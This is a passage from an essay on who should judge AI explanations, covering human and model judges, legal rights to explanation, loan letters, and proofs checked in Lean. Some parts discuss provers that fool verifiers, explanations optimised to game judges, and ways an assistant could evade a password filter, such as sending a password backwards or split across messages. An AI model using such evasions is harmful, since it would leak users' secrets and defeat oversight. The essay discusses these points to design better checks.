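and lower scores mean simpler explanations. Take the sentence "I had a bad day". If "bad" gets 90% of the weight and the other words share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.67 bits. If all five words get equal weight, it is 2.32 bits. But moving the 90% from "bad" to "had" leaves the score at 0.67, although the explanation has become absurd.

Three annotators compared pairs of such explanations for film reviews and chose the simpler one. Their choices matched the entropy score fairly well, with a correlation of −0.63 (negative because low entropy means simple), and they agreed closely with one another. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had defined the simpler explanation as the one that gave weight to fewer words, which is roughly what the entropy score measures. The annotators agreed much less about which explanation was easier to make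 sense of, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32, and those choices correlated only weakly with simplicity (0.27).

In *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, Sinha and colleagues also compared explanations with human rationales, the words that people had marked as their reasons for calling a text hateful. Simpler explanations tended to be closer to these rationales. The average correlation was 0.70 under the strictest way of combining people's marks, but only 0.27 under the loosest, which was no better than a meaningless baseline. They conclude in the abstract that simpler explanations "need not align with human rationales". They also found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less simple explanations, so choosing models by their simplicity score could favour less accurate ones.

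### Readers who follow the text and miss what mattered

People and models can agree that a trace is readable and both misjudge it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a trace had influenced a later one. The correct answers came from experiments that measured the effect of changing a step. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most people agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time.

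Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave language models a similar task. They measured the importance of a step by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its final answer. They estimated this by letting the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. When it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, the probability did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

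Capable model judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best score that measurement noise allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped a good deal on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on traces that ended in a right one.

The two studies used different traces and questions, so we can't tell from them whether people or models are better at judging traces. But they show that a trace may not be faithful even when people and models agree that it is, because both have only the text to go on.

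### Shared knowledge and private conventions

Judges that check the same thing can still disagree if one lacks the necessary knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, and measured how often the traces they flagged really were wrong. In maths, the weak models flagged errors more reliably when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility, with correlations of about 0.9. The result was similar for the logic puzzles when the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. For graduate-level science, the connection disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length.

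They suggest that a reader can check a line of algebra using what is on the page, but that checking a claim about chemistry takes facts a small model lacks. We would expect this difference from $K(A \mid J)$, and it limits what we can conclude from Kirchner and colleagues' result. Their contractors and their verifier could all do enough arithmetic for grade-school problems. A verifier with knowledge of organic chemistry might approve a solution that few contractors could check in 45 seconds, or even in an hour.

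Training can also give one judge knowledge that another lacks. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct. Over several rounds the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately (this result is also from the pilot). Even under the more successful reward, the verifier gave high scores to some wrong solutions that would fool hardly anyone. In one, the task is to work out how many trees a man needs if he burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February and each tree gives 75 logs. The solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and ends with 17 trees instead of the correct 8.

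A verifier can make such mistakes because it learns whatever separates good solutions from bad ones in its training data, and this may be style. Late in the first round, a tiny model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, apparently by their surface features. By the last round it could do no better than chance. Style was then less useful to the verifier, and checking the mathematics was more useful. People can check the mathematics too, which may be why the helpful prover's solutions also became easier for them.

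Drift in language can make two models disagree, just as it can a person and a model. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of the same model separately on the same problems and found that each copy developed its own quirks of language. They warn that if the drift goes far enough, one model may be unable to follow another's reasoning even when both were trained on the same tasks.

One possible remedy is to write for several readers at once, since a convention that suits one may be useless to the others. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained a model to produce reasoning for a group of listener models. The traces scored 94.1 for legibility, while training for correctness alone lowered the score to 2.1 points below the original model's. The direction matches what Kirchner and colleagues saw with people. However, the scorer and the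 listeners were all language models, so the traces could rely on conventions that these models share and people don't.

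## Which judge should certify an explanation as simple enough to trust?

Judges can disagree about whether an explanation is simple enough to trust, so the choice of judge should depend on what the explanation is for. A customer challenging a bank's decision, for example, needs a different explanation than an engineer repairing the bank's model.

Some systems need no explanation, such as the machines that sort mail by postal code (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*). People can do without an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long experience has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they have not fully stated what they want from a system. For example, a hospital might train a model to choose treatments that control cholesterol but forget to consider whether patients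 will keep taking the drugs. An explanation gives doctors a chance to notice the omission.

### Tests on real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task with the people who do it, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. They might predict a model's output, or work out what would have to change for the output to be different.
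- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

Tests on the real task give the best evidence but require the most resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a person to see which helps more. They consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. If experiments showed that doctors use trees of up to four levels well, researchers could reasonably compare new methods by their accuracy with four levels. Without such experiments, a proxy may measure the wrong thing. In the experiments with imaginary aliens, new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, so a proxy that only counted lines would not have captured the larger effect.

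When an explanation is for people, a model judge is also a proxy, so the same requirement for validation should apply. The validation has to cover the kind of explanation being judged, because GPT-4o's ratings resembled people's for one kind but not another.

*Interpretable to Whom?*, a 2018 workshop paper, argues that researchers should always specify the agent or task when they call a system interpretable, and it sorts agents by their role in relation to the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that roles mix up what people know with what they need. An auditor may need to inspect individual decisions as closely as the model's creators do, while knowing much less about machine learning. People can also have several roles or change roles. It is therefore better to describe a judge by background knowledge and task than by job title.

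### Who the law says must understand

European law already specifies who some explanations are for. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also showed her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the result the operator had received.

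An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to each value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. Complex calculations don't excuse a company from this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people give their side and contest the decision.

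In a dispute, a court or authority decides whether an explanation is good enough, but the explanation must be simple enough for the person affected. The words "actually applied" also require it to be faithful, which that person usually can't check. CK could see that something was wrong only because the score and the refusal contradicted each other. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority could also use this information to check whether the explanation is true.

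Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it. "Explanation accuracy" is a separate principle, and the two can conflict. For example, a neuroscience professor who explains a finding to students leaves out details that a colleague would need. Phillips and colleagues also note that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience, so new users' judgment of an explanation may not hold for those same users a year later.

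US credit law also requires both brevity and accuracy. According to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a lender must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it considered. Broniatowski uses a car's "check engine" light to illustrate how the needs of users and engineers differ. A mechanic wants to know that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver needs to know that it is time to see a mechanic.

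### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including credit-scoring systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left Article 86 unchanged. The article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and under the amendment, the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The amended text does not settle whether the right has any effect before then. Another law firm's guide, SRD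 Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns companies not to assume that the amendment delayed all their obligations.

For now, people who want an explanation of a credit decision can rely more safely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the court applied in CK's case. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It may add most where an official decides with the help of an AI system, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

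### Five criteria for choosing a judge

The judge should be someone who will act on the explanation or answer for the result. Someone who has to use an explanation will discover what it leaves out, and someone who will take the blame has a reason to look carefully. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, add that accountable people also need access to the evidence and the authority to decide. Without these, they may take the blame for a system they could not control. An inspector can certify a ladder without climbing it, as long as the tests reflect the weight and habits of the people who will. Other judges can likewise stand in for the user if experiments show that their verdicts match what users can do.

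**Known errors.** A certificate means little unless we know how often the judge is wrong. Let $b$ be the share of bad explanations among those submitted, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a bad one, and $t$ the chance that the judge accepts a good one. The share of accepted explanations that are bad is then

$$\frac{ab}{ab + t(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good explanations and 10% of bad ones. If 20% of the submissions are bad, about 3% of the accepted ones will be bad. If 80% of the submissions are bad, that figure rises to about 31% with the same judge. We therefore need to know what share of the submissions are bad, as well as how accurate the judge is.

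People's errors are hard to identify. *Unifying VXAI* cites studies in which people trusted a prediction more because it came with an explanation, often without examining that explanation. People's ratings also varied with the task and their cultural background. If a heat map suggests that an image classifier recognised a dog by the grass behind it, even careful people may be unable to tell whether the classifier or the method that drew the map is at fault.

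**Resistance to optimisation.** Developers can generate many explanations and keep the one the judge likes best. If a judge accepts only 1% of bad explanations, a developer who submits 200 independent bad ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted:

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Training can search much more efficiently than this. It can teach a model to exploit the judge's particular weaknesses, as with the autoencoder whose descriptions scored well despite being almost entirely false. People are vulnerable too, because a developer can select the wording that most persuades them. A sound proof checker is much safer because it accepts no invalid proofs. Simple counts are not safe, since a developer can improve the score by making a dictionary's features needlessly specific.

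The judge's errors should be independent of those of the model it is judging. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of cases. If the judge independently misses 5% of those mistakes, only 0.25% of cases will contain an unnoticed mistake. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, the figure could be close to 5%. In practice, the language models that predicted classifiers' decisions often made the same errors as the classifiers.

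People can share blind spots with models as well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". The translation is valid, so a reader who also pictures a man may never ask why the model chose it. The test data can also hide the reason. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that detects doctors and a neuron that detects men will behave identically on that data. To distinguish them, a judge needs other sentences, such as one about a male teacher.

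Experts' time is expensive, and some users have very little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a patient's bedside with scientific work, where someone may spend hours or days on a model's output. But one test can cover many uses. If 200 people each spend half an hour testing a lender's standard letter, the test takes 100 hours in total, or about a third of a second per letter if the lender sends a million of them.

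The table gives an approximate score for each kind of judge. It divides automated checkers into proof checkers and programs that count bits or parts, because their weaknesses differ.

| Criterion | People | Model judges | Proof checkers | Counts of bits or parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Good | Mixed: can act on an explanation but can't be held accountable | Poor | Poor |
| Known errors | Mixed: vary with the person and task | Mixed: vary with the kind of explanation | Good: false acceptances are very rare, though many true claims have no usable proof | Poor as a guide to understanding, unless tested with people |
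| Resistance to optimisation | Poor to mixed | Poor, especially if developers train against the judge | Good | Poor |
| Independence | Mixed | Poor if the judge resembles the model | Good, apart from mistakes in the statement to be proved | Mixed: depends on who chose what to count |
| Cost | Poor | Good | Mixed: checking is cheap but finding a proof may not be | Good |

Adding up these scores to choose a judge would be a mistake, because a proof checker does well on several criteria but can't test whether a loan applicant will understand a letter. Simplicity and faithfulness are different properties, so different judges can certify them.

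### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to assess loan applications and refuses Maria, who pays €900 a month towards other debts. The lender writes to tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had been paying €600 or less.

A program can check whether this is true by running the network on Maria's application with every whole number of euros from 0 to 900, keeping everything else the same. The network should approve the loan at every amount up to €600 and refuse it at every higher amount. The program might find that the network approves at €600 but refuses at €400 because of some quirk in its training. Neither Maria nor a model that only read the letter could discover this.

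The program can't determine whether the letter is simple enough, so the lender should test the letter on people with the same range of backgrounds as its applicants. It could give them letters about invented applicants and ask which facts affected the decision and what would have changed it. Some of the case files should contain a mistake, such as listing a debt as unpaid when the applicant has already repaid it. People who understand the letter should realise that the mistake gives the applicant grounds to contest the refusal. Asking them whether the letter is clear would not be enough, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't.

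A model judge could help filter out confusing drafts, but it should not make the final decision. It was probably trained on a lot of text about lending, so it might infer the reasons for a loan refusal from a letter that would puzzle most applicants.

A true and readable letter can still mislead by what it omits. Perhaps the network would also have approved Maria's loan if she had lived in a different postcode. A lender that always mentioned debts and never postcodes could send every applicant an accurate letter without revealing that postcodes mattered. Maria can't detect this from her own letter, but a regulator with access to the network could detect it by changing one kind of personal data at a time for a sample of applicants and comparing the effects with the reasons in their letters.

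So people with the applicants' backgrounds should certify that the letter is simple enough, and a program should certify that its claims about the network are true. The lender should be responsible for both, and a regulator should be able to repeat the checks and examine the choice of reasons. Even then, if 90% of people understand the letter, one applicant in ten won't, and the GDPR right to have a person review the decision is particularly important for them.

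### A model that never does some harmful thing

Suppose a company wants to let an AI assistant read and send its email, but first wants someone to certify that the assistant will never send a password to an outsider.

Testing can't prove that the assistant never leaks a password. If it leaks none in $n$ randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident only that its leak rate is below about $3/n$. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 leaks in a billion messages. This calculation also assumes that future messages will resemble the tests, but an attacker would look for unusual ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue about safety that nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system may fail.

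Explaining the assistant's internal mechanism may not solve this. Researchers might find a feature in the network that becomes active when someone asks for a password and causes the assistant to refuse. People would find this explanation clear, and a model judge might use it to predict refusals accurately. But Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in which a "refusal" feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Judges who had seen only the chats would have had no reason to reject it.

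Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's mechanisms to be testable by experiments that could prove them wrong, reproducible by other researchers on new data, and able to predict failures before anyone observes them. An explanation that met these standards would deserve more confidence than one that merely sounded right. But it would still be evidence only about the inputs researchers had tried, and the company is asking about all inputs.

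Of the available judges, only a proof checker could certify that a large language model will never leak a password. So far, compact proofs have given useful guarantees about a whole network only when it was very small. So no judge should certify this claim about a large language model, however simple and convincing the explanation.

The company could instead ask security experts for a weaker certificate, stating that the assistant leaked nothing in a stated set of tests, including attacks by people and by models from a different developer. Phillips and colleagues say that a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed. Similarly, a certificate based on tests should list the conditions it covers, and it should lapse if the company gives the assistant new tools.

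Alternatively, the company could base its guarantee on a short program that checks every outgoing message and blocks any that contains a stored password. A proof checker could verify this program whether or not anyone understood the network. However, the company could then honestly certify only that no message contains an exact copy of a stored password. The assistant could still send a password backwards or split it between two messages, so this guarantee is much weaker than the one the company originally wanted.

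### Who certifies the judge?

If a model judge certifies an explanation, someone has to certify that judge. If another model does that, someone has to certify that model too, and so on. Philosophers call this a regress of justification. The chain may never end, return to its starting point, or stop at something that nobody has certified.

Adding more model judges doesn't help much, because each is a large network about as hard to understand as the one before. Having two models certify each other is little better, since a shared blind spot could make them agree. Researchers can instead test a model judge on explanations they already know to be good or bad. Trust in the judge then rests on the people who decided which explanations were good. That is reasonable for routine work, but the test results may not hold once developers start optimising explanations to score well with that judge.

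With a formal proof, each thing to be checked is easier to inspect than the last. A network may have billions of weights and the proof about it millions of lines, but the trusted core of the proof checker is small enough for people to read. On this view, the regress ends with people who inspect the core and understand the statement it verified. They could be wrong, so this would not satisfy a determined sceptic. But many people, including anyone who doubts them, can examine the same short texts independently.

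This answer works well for the checker itself. The same core verifies every proof, so a careful inspection of the core benefits all of them, and each new proof gives people another reason to look for errors in the core. The statement being proved is a weaker point because it is often new, and only a few people may have read it.

The statement being proved may also be too complex for the people who rely on the proof to understand. For example, a statement that an assistant never reveals confidential information would need definitions of "reveal" and "confidential". If these ran to 500 pages, people would still be trusting something that nobody could follow.

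Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of explanation makes this objection more serious. They argue that people need explanations when they can't fully state what they want, for instance because their idea of fairness is too abstract to write into a program. But a proof checker needs a complete statement of the requirement, so it is most useful where people can state what they want precisely and have less need of an explanation.

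One response is to test whether people understand the statement, just as one would test an explanation. Readers could look at new examples, such as a password sent backwards or to a colleague's private address, and say whether the statement forbids them. If the definitions are precise enough for a program to apply, the program can work out the correct answers and compare them with the readers' answers. Readers who only felt that they understood the statement would get some answers wrong.

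It may also help to prove some short consequences of a long statement. For example, a checker could verify that the definition of a leak covers each of a hundred past incidents, though the definition might not cover the next one.

A third possibility is to divide the statement among experts. Zhu and colleagues argue that a group can understand something collectively without any member understanding all of it, as long as the members can find and combine the relevant expertise. A lawyer could check the definition of "confidential" while an engineer checks the definition of "reveal". But each definition might be sensible by itself while the two together leave a gap that neither expert was responsible for finding.

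These methods can help people understand a wider range of statements, but some statements will remain too complex. Even when a statement is short, people have to decide whether it covers what they care about. In the email example, a proof about the filter can't establish whether blocking exact copies of passwords is enough protection, so the company's security staff would have to decide.

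## What should be done when human and machine judgements differ?

An explanation that people like but a machine rejects is probably unfaithful. If a machine accepts an explanation that people can't follow, the explanation may still be accurate, and people have to decide how to use it.

### When people accept an explanation and a machine rejects it

Researchers should first check what the machine measured. If the explanation took many bits to encode, or a language model had trouble using it, people may still find it easy. The disagreement is more serious if the machine compared the explanation with the network and found a mismatch, because an explanation's faithfulness to the network doesn't depend on the audience.

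Suppose a network examines chest X-rays for pneumonia, and its developers say it responds to cloudy patches in the lungs. Radiologists find this convincing because pneumonia does cause cloudy patches. But in an automated test on scans from another hospital, the explanation predicts the network's output badly. The network may instead be responding to a mark that portable scanners print on their images, since hospitals often use these scanners for their sickest patients.

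Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three criteria, adapted from work by Harding, for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a network represents a property such as cloudiness:

- Information: a simple program can read the property off the activity.
- Use: the network gets worse at its task if researchers remove this information.
- Misrepresentation: researchers can make the network treat an input as having the property by copying in activity from an input that does have it.

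In the X-ray example, the information test is too easy to pass. Cloudy patches and scanner marks tend to occur together, so a program might be able to detect cloudiness from the network's activity even if the network never used that information. Researchers should therefore also check whether the network's answers change when they remove the information about cloudiness, or copy it from a sick patient's scan into the processing of a healthy patient's. They should do the same with the information about the scanner mark. If only the changes to the mark affect the answers, the developers' explanation is wrong. If removing cloudiness changes nothing, the network may have used the mark instead, so researchers should also try removing both at once.

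Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a similar test on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They point out that a network's activity can contain a concept that the network doesn't use. They therefore strengthened the activity for a known strategic theme while the network tried puzzles that required it. If $z$ is the original activity and $v$ is the direction that stands for the concept, the new activity is

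$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. This could raise the share of puzzles the network solved, and it helped most when $v$ had already identified the concept accurately in other positions. The concept therefore influenced the network's moves.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well. They suggest calling its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with $M$ for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

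If further tests confirm the mismatch, the developers should withdraw their claim about the network, even if the claim still describes pneumonia well. They could keep an approximate explanation as a rule of thumb if they state how often it fails and for which patients. Sometimes the machine's test will be at fault, as may have happened when the coset explanation got a guarantee of 0%.

### When a machine accepts an explanation that people can't follow

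Researchers should find out what is stopping people from understanding the explanation. They could give some readers more time and others a short course on the unfamiliar concepts. People can translate the explanation, which changes $A$ in $K(A \mid J)$, or learn something new, which changes $J$. If neither is practical, they can accept the machine's judgement without understanding the explanation, or withhold their trust and settle for a weaker claim.

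### Translating the explanation

Translation is attractive because it requires the least effort from the reader. Kim and Lee's translator rewrote solutions for a small model with almost no loss of accuracy, but translating for people can be much harder, as a recent mathematical proof shows.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published no readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take almost three years at two minutes a page and eight hours a day.

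Within two days the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. Rubinstein says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves one necessary bound unproved. Readers can learn from these texts how the argument fits together, but they still have to rely on Lean for the missing parts.

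A translation also needs its own judges to decide whether people can use it and whether it is accurate. Researchers should compare the translation directly with the network instead of with the original explanation. If the original matches the network on 98% of inputs and the translation matches the original on 98%, the translation might match the network on only 96%. A translator should list what the translation leaves out, as Rubinstein does.

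### Teaching people the missing concepts

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person. They assumed that the network stores each concept as a direction in its activity and looked for directions that explain its plans.

To find concepts that might be new to people, Schut and colleagues compared the activity of AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activity on the same number from human games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied. But in a late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, which suggested that AlphaZero's games might contain something that human games lacked. The researchers kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on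 human games. Another AI agent that didn't know the concept also had to be able to learn it from examples.

They then taught some of these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
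|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the tests were small. Each grandmaster saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, so each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle.

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, then retreats it. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of the opponent's king, so AlphaZero can later sacrifice its queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square AlphaZero would have retreated to. This player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson, and in two of four new ones afterwards.

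The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Players can also learn to find a network's moves without forming the concept the network uses.

Schut and colleagues taught with examples alone, but Hewitt and colleagues also want to name new concepts. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of better and worse responses. One of their words controls the length of a response, and another makes responses more varied. A third, $\text{good}_M$, stands for the model's own idea of a good response. People can use this word in a request and study the model's response.

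One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse. People without a word for "house" could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also admit that people can name a concept without understanding it. Lewis's "F-like" shows how easily a new word can shorten an explanation without making it useful.

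Suppose a concept takes 20 hours to learn and saves half an hour on each explanation that uses it. An auditor would recover the time after 40 explanations, but a loan applicant who reads a single letter never would. Teaching such concepts therefore suits professionals better than the people whom a model's decisions affect.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models explain themselves in conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and adapt its explanations. For example, a chess model might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and choose puzzles accordingly. This could help because readers differ too much for a single written explanation to suit everyone.

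Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method relies on the model to cooperate. They consider other methods better for high-stakes uses in which a model might deceive people. They also suggest altering a model's internal activity while questioning it, then comparing its answers with the known changes. Controlled experiments are difficult because each user's replies change the explanation. But researchers could still test users afterwards, without the model's help, on what the network does, to check whether a persuasive model has taught them a simple but false account of itself.

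### Accepting the verdict without understanding it

Mathematicians have debated for decades whether to accept proofs that nobody can follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand.

In his 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof gave mathematicians knowledge that rested partly on experience, like knowledge in physics. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, which means reading it through and confirming each step. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof, so people had to rely on evidence that computers work properly. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues accept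 a result because "Simon says" it is true. The difference is that people have good, though still empirical, evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long hand calculations also require trust in whoever does them. Tymoczko was right that people have a different reason for believing a theorem whose proof they haven't surveyed. But when they decide whether to rely on the theorem, the chance of an error matters more than the kind of reason, and a good proof checker makes far fewer errors than a tired mathematician.

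Checking every step of a proof doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls doing this for a difficult proof as a student, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He also writes that he gave up on fully understanding some well-known theorems and trusted their authors and other readers.

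In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to $n$ variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, with a proof checked in Lean.

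In the case of the exponential time hypothesis, people accepted the machine's judgement first and came to understand the result later. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible method. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts". Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and develop their proof, but say that the main ideas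 were their own.

Even people who never read a proof need to understand what it establishes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement that Lean had verified and found it correct, although its bound is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method just tries every combination on problems with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A programmer who knew only that a faster method exists might wrongly expect it to be useful.

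The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar care in checking Alpöge's proof. Within a day, volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the proof was valid. They copied the statement into a separate file, which people could read without the 17 million lines of code, and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Anyone who submits a long proof about a neural network could follow the same procedure.

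Accepting a verdict in this way is reasonable when people only need to know that a claim is true, but they learn little they can use elsewhere. If the network or its task changes, they may not know whether the claim still holds.

### How far the parallel with mathematics holds

The parallel is closest when a proof checker verifies a short, exact claim about a network, such as "this network picks the largest of four numbers at least 95% of the time". The verified claim is a theorem about a particular set of weights, and people can rely on it as they rely on other theorems.

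However, people have less freedom to simplify a network than a proof. To refute the exponential time hypothesis, mathematicians needed only one sufficiently fast method, so O'Donnell and Kintali could look for simpler ones. Researchers who explain how a network works have to describe the method it actually uses, even if a simpler method would give the same answers. If someone finds a simpler method that is just as good, it may be better to use it instead of the network. A proof of the network's accuracy doesn't have to follow its method, but it still has to account for all the small irregularities that training left in the weights.

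Mathematicians can also take their time, because a theorem stays proved. Many would study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for years. A company might replace a network within months, and each new version would need a new proof, which few people outside the company may have reason to simplify.

Most machine verdicts about large networks are scores from language models, not proofs. A model judge that approves an explanation resembles Simon more than Lean, because people have to accept its verdict on trust. Accepting that verdict without understanding the explanation is reasonable only if the judge does well on the criteria for choosing a judge, especially known errors and resistance to optimisation.

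### Withholding trust and claiming less

People should not rely on an explanation they can't follow if they have no good reason to trust the machine that accepted it. They may still be able to defend a weaker claim. The statement OpenAI verified in Lean has a weaker bound than the one in its paper, but it is strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Rubinstein's guide claims only that the Riemann hypothesis follows if thirteen other statements are true.

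Developers can weaken claims about networks in the same ways. They might guarantee 90% accuracy instead of 99%, or cover only messages below a certain length. A conditional claim can be especially useful if a program can check the condition while the network is running. For example, if researchers understand how a medical network handles adults but not children, a hospital could use the explanation for adults and send every child's case to a doctor.

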